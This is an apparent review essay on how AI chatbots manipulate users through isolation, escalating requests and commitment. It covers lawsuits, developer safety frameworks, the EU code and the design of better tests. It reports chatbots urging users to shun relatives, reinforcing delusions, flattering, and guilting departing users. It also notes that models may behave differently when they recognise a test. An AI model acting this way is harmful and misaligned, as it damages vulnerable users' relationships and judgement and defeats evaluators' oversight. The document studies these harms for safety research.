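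The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying it didn't sound like them. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

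The study examined each conversation separately, so the 1,140 severe cases might come from 1,140 people who each had one bad conversation, or from about 140 who came back every day. The difference is crucial for measuring escalation and isolation. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of their classifier's scores fell within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe.

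### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of people who died by suicide or suffered severe delusions after using ChatGPT. Brooks is a plaintiff. According to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special*, in at least three cases ChatGPT allegedly encouraged users to cut off people close to them. In others, it allegedly reinforced delusions that separated users from anyone who didn't share them.

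The mother of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14, made a similar claim in an earlier suit against Character.AI. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots and withdrawn from offline activities.

Amanda Montell, a linguist who studies the language cults use to recruit people, sees a resemblance to cult recruitment in some chatbot conversations. In Futurism's *Bad Influence*, she describes a "folie à deux", or shared delusion, in which the user and ChatGPT work each other up. She thinks this is isolating because nobody else can understand the new version of reality. Her comparison explains how a user could become isolated even if the chatbot never criticises their family. A chatbot can't control a user's surroundings as the Unification Church's workshop organisers did, but it is available at three in the morning, when friends are asleep.

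OpenAI has called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking". It told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Misaligned* (2026) that it had continued, with advice from clinicians, to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm sensitive conversations and guide people towards real-world support.

Character.AI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had reached a comprehensive settlement with the families suing it. A settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the harm, because it ends the dispute without a trial. Brooks was still pursuing his claim against OpenAI in March 2026, when Milton wrote about him.

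Lawsuits are a poor guide to what usually happens, even if every quotation in the complaints is accurate. Lawyers choose cases with serious harm and striking transcripts, and they quote the passages that help their clients. The complaints can show that a chatbot can tell someone to avoid their family. Researchers need conversations that did not lead to lawsuits to estimate how often this happens, or whether people who are told this see less of their relatives.

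The experience of Jacob Irwin, one of the plaintiffs, suggests why those relationships matter. Doctors repeatedly held him in medical and psychiatric facilities after his conversations with ChatGPT. A lawyer involved in the litigation believes he survived only because his mother kept trying to get him care.

### Do users lose touch with other people?

A transcript can contain a discouraging remark about a friend, but it rarely shows whether the user saw that friend less often. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial that came closer to measuring this, *Love, Actually?* by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues (2026). It found that, for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, in which lonely people may be more likely to use AI companions.

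Other research has found that companions reduce loneliness. The two findings are compatible, because loneliness is a feeling and isolation is a lack of contact. A man who talks to a companion every evening may feel less lonely while seeing his friends half as often. Researchers who measured only loneliness would count him as a success, and they could miss that he now had fewer people to consult before making a large investment.

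Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to identify such changes from transcripts. They separated how a person relies on an AI from what harm follows, which earlier work often combined. They count reliance as excessive when, for example, it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. Affection and frequent use don't qualify on their own. Their categories of harm include damage to particular relationships and a shrinking social network.

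Nguyen and colleagues applied these categories to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2 per cent of the histories and observable harm in 12 of them (10.5 per cent). The behaviour appeared in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages. They conclude that it doesn't necessarily lead to harm, but that recurring combinations are a useful warning sign. The gap between the two percentages is a reason not to treat signs of overreliance as proof of harm.

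But many of the histories were too short to show isolation developing. Of the 63 users whose records had usable dates, half had histories covering less than about two and a half hours, though a few much longer ones pulled the average up to 92 days. Harm also had to appear in the conversation before anyone could label it, and a user who has stopped seeing a friend may have no reason to mention it.

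The researchers also removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, to avoid mistaking a character's distress for the user's. But the line between fiction and belief isn't always clear. One person whose logs Moore and colleagues studied began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

This evidence doesn't show whether heavy users are addicted, because hours of use and declarations of love could also come from an absorbing hobby or an ordinary attachment. Stronger evidence would be that someone had tried to cut down and failed, or had kept going despite losing sleep, work or friends.

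### Manipulation without a plan

A chatbot can produce some of the same patterns as a romance scammer's deliberate kindness without any comparable purpose, because its training or its maker's business decisions favoured replies that had this effect.

Suppose a user complains that her sister is being unreasonable. One reply takes her side, and another asks what the sister might have meant. If users rate the first kind of reply higher, training on their ratings will make it more common. The system may eventually side with users against their relatives regularly, although nobody intended to harm their families. Selecting for engagement can have a similar effect. A company that keeps whichever version of a companion keeps users talking longest may end up with one that hints that there is more to discuss whenever a user says goodbye.

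Anthropic's study partly supports this explanation. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate disempowerment potential were rated favorably more often than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on advice in ways that often led to regret. Ratings given immediately after a reply can't capture regret that develops later.

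The researchers then tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and helps to train the assistant. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and used the preference model to choose the best. If the model rewarded disempowering answers, it should have chosen them more often as the number of options grew, but their share hardly changed. So this model neither rewarded nor penalised disempowering answers on these prompts.

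The evidence from companion apps is similarly mixed. Flourish was the only app without paid extras at the time of the audit and the only one that never replied manipulatively to a goodbye, which fits the idea that commercial pressure matters. But PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, and Chai replied manipulatively less than a quarter as often as either of the other two. Differences in the underlying models or in the characters available on each app may explain much of the variation.

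Imitation is another possible cause. People tell departing guests that they're leaving too soon, and jealous lovers in novels threaten to harm themselves. A language model trained on human writing can reproduce both, even if it was never rewarded for keeping users online. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion apps are designed to hold on to their users, but we can't tell from interviews with users whether the cause is deliberate design or imitation. Internal records of what a company measured and which versions it kept would be much better evidence.

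Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a guilt-inducing goodbye is manipulative regardless of what produced it. Intent matters more for assigning blame. A company may not have foreseen this behavior, but if it learns that its app pressures a third of departing users and keeps rewarding the replies that do so, it can no longer call the pressure accidental.

The cause of the behaviour also determines which tests and remedies will work. CogManip's judge read the tested model's private strategy notes, but a model that has only learned to agree with its users may have no strategy to record. If approval ratings caused the behaviour, telling the model not to manipulate may help less than changing what the ratings reward, for instance by asking users a month later whether the advice was good.

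## What developers and the EU code of practice test before release

AI companies can test a model for manipulation before release, or watch for it afterwards in real use. Many companies publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if a model has them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and companies disagree about whether to include manipulation.

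### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The April 2026 version (Google, 2026) defines a "critical capability level" for it, a point at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm that would not have happened without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

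Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It uses an alert threshold to warn staff that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Before widely releasing a model that has reached that level, Google requires protections and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Later versions need another full assessment only if they have gained capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement, so an update that made a chatbot clingier but no more capable might not need one.

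The threshold covers misuse, so it applies most clearly to someone who uses a model to manipulate others, such as a syndicate running romance scams. It fits less well when a companion app discourages users from seeing their friends without being told to. The threshold also concerns harm on a severe scale. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework focuses on harmful outcomes, which leaves aside process harm.

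Google's definition refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include months of daily contact. But in its published human studies, each participant talked to the model in a single sitting. The studies' labels only partly covered isolation and did not cover escalation or commitment. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the method behind these studies is also the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

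King says that Google is exploring how to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and will next study audio, video, images and AI agents. King doesn't mention plans to test repeated conversations with the same person. An agent that can send messages unprompted would make such conversations easier to study, since it could return to a request days later.

Google's newer safety documents discuss manipulation at length. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on it that covers how someone might misuse the model, an assessment against the critical level and testing by outside organisations. A separate part of the report describes tests of safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Good results on those tests would not show whether Google can stop someone from using the model to manipulate people.

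A capability threshold also does not measure whether a model will agree to a harmful request. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion, even when the researchers used no tricks to get round its safeguards. The GPT and Claude models they tested almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Google had judged Gemini 3 safe to release, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because a model can be willing to argue for anything without being persuasive enough to reach the threshold. King notes that Google tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism separately.

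### OpenAI's move from persuasion to emotional reliance

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In one of the company's tests, MakeMePay, a model played a con artist trying to get money from a second model. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4.5 system card, its document on the model's safety tests, that GPT-4.5 often succeeded by asking for very small sums.

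A salesperson using the foot-in-the-door technique might also begin with a small request. But MakeMePay scored how often the second model paid and how much, so it couldn't show whether a small gift made a larger one more likely.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks. The revised framework tracks only capabilities that could plausibly cause severe harm that is new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it usually works slowly, and a company can often intervene before the damage is done.

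OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by specifying in writing how its models should behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures suit organised political persuasion better than a private conversation in which a chatbot gradually becomes someone's only confidant.

Later in 2025, OpenAI began testing for that second problem under the name "emotional reliance". In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October. It used AI models to check whether replies broke its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. In an accompanying blog post, OpenAI reported that compliance in difficult conversations rose from 50 to 97 per cent, and said it would make emotional reliance a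 standard part of testing before release.

OpenAI's description of unhealthy reliance comes close to a label for isolation, because it includes an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships with people. Clinicians helped define this reliance, and the company trained the model to discourage it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. The score measures how often the model's replies follow the policy, but not whether users keep seeing their friends.

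OpenAI's recent models may also be better at recognising danger that builds up gradually. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including when harm emerges from the context and not from an explicit request. That ability would help a model notice a user becoming isolated. However, the reported improvement covers high-severity scenarios in general and doesn't measure escalation or isolation specifically.

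A good result may also reflect the test conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI cautions in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A model that recognises a test for emotional dependence might encourage a simulated user to phone a friend, but behave differently with a real user.

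### Anthropic's constitution and wellbeing tests

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that explains how they should behave and why. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them.

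It also covers dependence. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. If someone turns to it for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help. This rule is directly relevant to isolation, but it is not evidence of how Claude behaves.

Some of Anthropic's published tests show how much the length of a conversation can affect a model's responses. In December 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 per cent of longer conversations. When Anthropic had the model take over real conversations in which an earlier Claude model had written the replies, the figure fell to 70 per cent. The company explained that a model treats the earlier replies as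 its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course.

These tests concern a crisis, not manipulation, and the three sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty as well as length. Even so, a company that had tested only single messages would have seen almost none of the problem. Anthropic has also had one model probe another over dozens of exchanges, while a third scores the transcripts for flattery and the encouragement of delusions. Both labels fit Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, but neither directly records whether a model asks for more and more, or uses a person's earlier agreement to get them to agree again.

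### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can meet them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the European market, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

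xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the model's "dual-use capabilities", alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. An election campaign run by chatbots clearly fits this description, but a chatbot that separates one lonely user from his family fits only if the same thing happens to many others.

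Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art. They can choose among benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations, studies with people and other methods, and they must normally involve independent evaluators. The code does not set a minimum length for conversations, require repeated sessions or list tactics that evaluators must label. A company could therefore test conversations of several turns, as the code's description suggests, with no further contact on a later day.

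The code also makes it harder for outsiders to know what a company has tested. Signatories send a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. If a public system card has no result for repeated conversations, readers can't tell from the card alone whether the company never ran the test or ran it and showed the result only to the regulator.

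### Article 5 and significant harm

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. It has applied since February 2025 and covers much more than the largest models. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four things are true:

- The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision.
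- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Developers who follow the code look for a risk to society before anyone is hurt. Article 5 can apply when a system harms a single person, but the harm has to be significant. The guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people talking for about 40 seconds, which is almost certainly not significant harm. A chatbot that used the same pressure to talk someone out of their savings might cause significant harm. Under the Act's introduction, harm can also accumulate over time, and the company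 need not have intended it.

The third condition is difficult to prove because it requires judging what the person would have decided without the manipulation, and a regulator with one victim's chat logs has no comparison group. Controlled tests could help by showing whether the same technique changes other people's decisions.

### Watching for manipulation after release

The developers' case for relying on usage policies and monitoring is stronger for manipulation than for biological weapons. Someone may need instructions for a weapon only once, but a manipulator usually has to keep talking to the victim, which gives the company time to notice and close the account. Monitoring also covers people with real friends and savings, over longer periods than any experiment before release could. Google's *Progress Report* describes monitoring by automated systems and human reviewers, who draw on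 usage logs, user feedback and reports from outside the company.

Monitoring can also show how common a problem is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, far more than any experiment could recruit. But the estimate does not show how many of them became attached because ChatGPT encouraged it, or how many now spend less time with other people.

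To find that out, the company would need the same labels that are missing from tests before release. It would also have to connect conversations held weeks apart, which means keeping and analysing more of what people say in private. Keeping more conversations would not help the company spot early commitments unless it had a category for them.

OpenAI encountered a version of this problem in April 2025, ten days after it revised its framework. It released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days after users complained. The company later explained that it had no specific test for flattery before release. It had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its measurements favored the update because they recorded approval. Monitoring in the broad sense worked, since public complaints exposed the problem quickly. But people who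 are becoming isolated may not complain, especially if they think the chatbot is the only one who understands them.

Monitoring also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can run it where the developer can't see the conversations. Google recommends less protection against theft for models that reach its manipulation threshold than for models that greatly accelerate AI research, because it thinks manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself. A sceptical friend or relative is one such defence, but a manipulator can remove it by isolating the target.

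## What the evaluations miss and how to test for it

Each cell in this table lists the answers to the coverage test's four questions in order: whether the tactic could occur, whether it had a label, whether researchers measured its effect, and whether a comparison isolated that effect.

| Evaluation | Escalation | Isolation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, finance and health experiments (Akbulut and colleagues) | Mostly in the survey; no label; final choices recorded; no comparison | Partly; doubt about sources labelled; outside contact not measured; no comparison | Mostly in the survey; no label; final choices recorded; no comparison |
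| Seven-day romance-baiting test (Gressel and colleagues) | Intimacy only; no label; trust and one request measured; no comparison | Not attempted; no label; not measured; no comparison | Time invested only; no label; one request measured; no comparison |
| Petition experiments (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues) | Yes, on instruction; participants' ratings; signatures counted; no matched comparison | Not attempted; no label; not measured; no comparison | Yes, on instruction; participants' ratings; signatures counted; no matched comparison |
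| CogManip (Yue and colleagues) | Little time; no label; simulated reaction only; no comparison | Yes; part of a dependence label; simulated reaction only; no comparison | Possible; no label; simulated reaction only; no comparison |
| INTIMA (Kaffee and colleagues) | One reply only; no label; not measured; no comparison | Yes; labelled; not measured; no comparison | One reply only; no label; not measured; no comparison |
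| OpenAI's emotional reliance test | Unclear; no published label; not measured; no comparison | Yes; exclusive attachment labelled; outside contact not measured; no comparison | Unclear; no published label; not measured; no comparison |
| One week of Claude conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Within one conversation; no separate label; not measured; no comparison | Yes; no separate label; outside contact not measured; no comparison | Possible; no label; not measured; no comparison |
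| Donated companion chats (Nguyen and colleagues) | Yes, in long histories; no separate label; not measured; no comparison | Yes; shrinking networks labelled; only what users mention; no comparison | Possible; no label; not measured; no comparison |

None of the eight evaluations includes a comparison that tests any of the three tactics separately. Five label some part of isolation, but only the petition experiments recorded commitment, by asking participants about it afterwards. Developers could add the missing labels to tests they already run, but the missing comparisons need new experiments, mostly with people.

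### Three groups, one final request

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can get people to keep an unpaid diary for a week by asking for smaller favours first. They enrol participants on Monday and randomly assign them to three groups. On Friday, the chatbot uses the same words to ask everyone to keep the diary.

- The immediate group has not talked to the chatbot before Friday.
- The favours group talks to it for ten minutes on Monday and again on Wednesday. It asks for a one-minute rating the first time and a five-minute form the second.
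- The conversation group talks to it on the same days, for just as long and about the same subjects, but it asks for no favours.

Suppose 20 per cent of the immediate group agree to keep the diary, compared with 30 per cent of the conversation group and 40 per cent of the favours group. The ten-point difference between the first two groups is the effect of talking, which includes liking the chatbot and anything it said about diaries. The further ten points in the favours group are the effect of the small requests. Researchers who compared only the favours group with the immediate group would attribute all 20 points to the requests.

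The days between the requests matter because people in one foot-in-the-door study became less willing to agree when the same person asked again immediately. Researchers should also set the length of the conversations in advance.

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. By that standard, detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent takes about 82 people per group. But in this example the small requests account only for the rise from 30 to 40 per cent, and detecting that takes about 356 people per group, or 1,068 across the three groups. With 82 per group, the researchers would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting it, and could easily conclude that the small requests make no difference.

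They also need to allow for people who leave. In the seven-day test, 10 of the 32 participants withdrew. If the same share left the diary study and the researchers counted them as refusing, the rates of 20 and 40 per cent would fall to about 14 and 28. Detecting that difference would take about 135 people per group instead of 82.

The favours group combines escalation with commitment, because the requests grow and people have already agreed to earlier ones. To separate the two, researchers could add a group that receives the same number of requests before the diary, each taking only a minute. If this group agreed to the diary as often as the favours group, increasing the size of the requests would be adding little. To study commitment, the chatbot could, just before the final request, remind a randomly chosen half of the favours group what they had already done.

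These experiments measure efficacy, so the researchers decide what the chatbot asks for. To measure propensity, they would give a model a goal and let it choose its own requests over several sessions with a simulated user. For each request, they would record how many minutes or pounds it involved, who raised it, how the user answered, and whether the model later cited an earlier agreement. A judge could then label escalation from the figures instead of its impression of the tone.

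Longer tests find more failures. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play AI companions while simulated users pushed them towards harmful behaviour such as control or manipulation. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8 per cent with one turn to 28.1 per cent with seven. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 83.6 per cent did so later than the first reply, and 15.9 per cent did so only in the last two replies.

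But more replies also mean more chances to fail. If each reply had carried an independent 9.8 per cent risk of failure, about 51 per cent of the seven-turn conversations would have contained one. The actual rise was smaller, so it isn't evidence that the models behaved worse as the relationship developed. The simulated users also applied the pressure, and a model that gives in to pressure may not escalate on its own.

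### A friend who disagrees

A test for isolation needs a scenario in which someone disagrees with the model's recommendation, such as the user's sister, who thinks an investment is a bad idea. Testers should vary whether she is right. If she has spotted a hidden fee, a good model will tell the user to listen to her. If she has misread the contract, it can explain her mistake without questioning her motives. Some versions should include a history of her stealing from the user, so that warning the user about her is good advice.

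The judge would label whether each reply encourages the user to consult her sister, leaves the decision to the user, discourages the conversation or attacks the sister's motives. Some existing labels come close. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight risky behaviours in AI replies. One is "human-replacement encouragement", in which a model presents itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them. Another is asking a user to stay because of the model's own supposed emotional needs. But a reply that told the user not to worry her sister with the details would fit neither definition.

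The best detector averaged a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76 across the eight behaviours, so about 14 per cent of its warnings were false and it missed about 24 per cent of the real cases. The researchers had chosen the test examples to include many risky replies. Such replies are rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the warnings there would probably be false.

A judge also needs to be able to give a conversation several labels. The instructions in *AICompanionBench* (2026) list control and manipulation separately but allow only one category per conversation. If a companion flattered a user and also told her to stop seeing her friends, the conversation would receive a single label, and the tester might never learn that the companion had tried to separate her from her friends.

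Advice to see other people can also be unhelpful. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes companions that suggested "talk to someone" to users who were already isolated. A judge that rewarded every such suggestion would give full marks to a useless reply. A reply should score higher if it helps the user think of a particular person to call or a local group to join.

Researchers could find out whether participants keep in touch with friends and relatives by asking them every week how many hours they spent with other people in person, whom they phoned, and whom they would consult before spending £500. A friend who has agreed to take part could answer some of the same questions.

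Researchers need to survey people before they start using a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more deeply engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But the analysis used in-person time only from the follow-up, and that time may already have been low when people started using chatbots. The 63 per cent who didn't return may also have differed from those who did, since people who had become withdrawn or lost interest in chatbots had reasons to ignore the second survey.

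Individual stories are just as hard to interpret. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a woman says she stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her evenings texting her AI companion. She was also preparing for a major exam. Another woman turned to a companion after a break-up and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Random assignment would help because exams and break-ups should then be about equally common in each group.

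Trials lasting several weeks are practical. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the type of conversation and the use of text or voice affected emotional dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports another four-week study, which varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. Attachment peaked when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, so a trial that compared the most extreme version with an ordinary chatbot could underestimate the risk from a milder one.

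### After a no or a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned replies to a user's goodbye, so their experiment has the kind of comparison that the tests in the table lack. Testers could use the same method for refused requests and follow the conversation for longer.

After each refusal, the judge would record whether the system accepted the answer, offered relevant information, repeated the request or added pressure such as guilt. It would also read the next session, because a system that accepts a refusal can still repeat the request later.

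People who leave an AI companion often come back. Seven of the 16 young adults that Chen and Hiniker interviewed had broken up with one, and five later returned. Some said they were lonely without it. A test that ended at the breakup would record seven departures and miss whether the companion welcomed people back or made them feel guilty for leaving.

Users' complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of record. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that followed a script of manipulative behaviours. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4 per cent of the time, and followed the AI's recommendation in 77 per cent of those cases.

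### What zero cases can rule out

Some harms may be too rare for an experiment to detect. Suppose 300 people use a chatbot for a month and none of them breaks off contact with their family. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, because at that rate a group of 300 would contain no cases about 5 per cent of the time. With 22 people, the number who finished the seven-day test, zero cases would be compatible with a rate of about 13 per cent. Dividing three by the number of people gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

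One per cent of a million users is 10,000 people. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need to test about 30,000 participants and find no cases. Even fairly common outcomes may not appear in a small group. About 4 per cent of guests at the Unification Church's London workshops were still full-time members two years later, but a random group of 22 guests would have included none of them about 41 per cent of the time.

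The limit applies only to people like those in the study. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress before enrolling them. This protected people who might have been hurt, but researchers would learn little about lonely or distressed users from a clean result. Losing touch with participants causes a similar problem. If researchers can't reach 30 of their 300 participants at the end of the month, all of the cases could be among those 30.

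Evaluators can afford to run 30,000 simulated conversations. These can set an upper limit on how often a model tells users to avoid their families in the scenarios tested, but not on how many people would obey. A company that reports "no cases" should publish how many people or conversations it tested and the highest rate of cases that the test could have missed.

### Experiments that add protection

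Researchers can give all participants the same chatbot and randomly choose who also receives some protection from it, instead of adding a harmful tactic for some of them.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning in this way. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political subjects with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by about 48 per cent and didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

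Dropout rates can differ between groups even when an experiment takes one sitting. In the second experiment, 7.9 per cent of the control group left after random assignment, as did 11.6 per cent of those who received the more specific warning. The gap could be due to chance, but if the warning had driven away the people who were easiest to persuade, those who stayed would have looked better protected than they were. Orchinik and Rand checked for this by leaving out the group that received the more specific warning, and the estimated reduction barely changed.

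Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly assigned people to see or not see alerts when software detected manipulation. People followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without alerts and 53.7 per cent with them. When the alerts also required a written response, people followed 63 per cent, which was not significantly different from having no alerts. With only about 30 people per group, the study can't show that the extra work made the alerts less effective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* used a similar design, in which everyone talked to the same manipulative AI but only some people saw its tactics marked on the screen.

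These three studies still exposed their control groups to deliberate persuasion or manipulation. That is acceptable in a chat about housing policy, but not when the chatbot is trying to isolate someone. In a study of isolation, the control group could use a commercial chatbot its members already use, unmodified. The other group would use the same chatbot, except that it would also suggest discussing any large decision with someone they trust. In a study of refusals, the change could instead be a rule that the chatbot accepts the user's first no.

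This design could show whether the suggestion led people to see more of their friends, but not whether the ordinary chatbot had been reducing contact. The suggestion might bring people together with friends they had neglected for years. Protection can also make people resist good advice. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

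### Harmless requests and rules for stopping

The final request should do no harm even if everyone agrees to it. Filling in the diary takes some time, so it is easy to compare with the smaller favours. In the Google DeepMind experiments, participants could give up at most a bonus of a few pounds. Requests like these can show whether asking for small favours first makes people more likely to agree, but not how many people would hand over their savings. Still, a tactic that fails to get people to fill in a diary is less likely to get them to hand over their savings.

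Studies that deceive participants also have to debrief them properly. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood the deception. If the debriefing were only a page of text, someone might skim it and go on believing in a supplement that the researchers had invented.

Studies that last weeks need rules for stopping early. In the seven-day test, software scanned incoming messages for worrying words, and staff reviewed the conversations twice a day. The researchers had rules for ending a person's participation and referring them for help, and participants could have their data deleted after learning about the deception. A study of isolation should add a rule about contact with other people. For example, if someone's hours with friends and family fell by half for two weeks in a row, a person outside the research team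 could call them and pause their access to the chatbot.

Withdrawing participants early protects them, but it can also hide harm, because the people withdrawn are likely to be those the chatbot affected most. If the analysis includes only people who finished the month, the chatbot will look safer than it was. The researchers should decide in advance to count a withdrawal for loss of social contact as a harmful outcome, and keep asking those people about their social contact if they consent.

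### Checking simulated users and reading whole histories

Simulated users can replace people in tests where the request would be too harmful, provided that they respond to harmless requests as people do. Their responses need to reproduce the differences between groups as well as the average. In the diary example, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of people agreed in the three groups. If 30 per cent of simulated users agreed in every group, the average would be right, but the small requests would have had no effect on the simulated users.

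How researchers choose the simulated user also matters. Liao and colleagues compared several models in that role and used the one that drew the most unsafe behaviour out of the companions. This helps to find failures, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate of what ordinary users would encounter. Labelling the conversations accurately doesn't correct for this. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), where simulated people talked to Replika, the automatic safety labels matched human ones in 86.8 per cent of 250 exchanges, but real users might have said quite different things.

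To study tactics that take months, researchers need real conversation histories, which are among people's most private records. Nguyen and colleagues used open models on their own computers to analyse donated chats, so no outside company received them, and lightly paraphrased the passages they quoted. The models satisfactorily detected 12 of the 14 behaviours linked to overreliance in at least one set-up. But only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to donate their chats, and 37 of those sent only screenshots. People who felt ashamed of their conversations may have been especially likely to refuse.

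Akpinar and colleagues apply their labels only to the AI's replies, which reduces the need to annotate users' private messages. A cheap first filter cut calls to a more expensive model judge by 97.1 per cent on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. In conversations connected with delusions, the warnings tended to cluster, which is a reason to count them across a whole history rather than treat each one separately.

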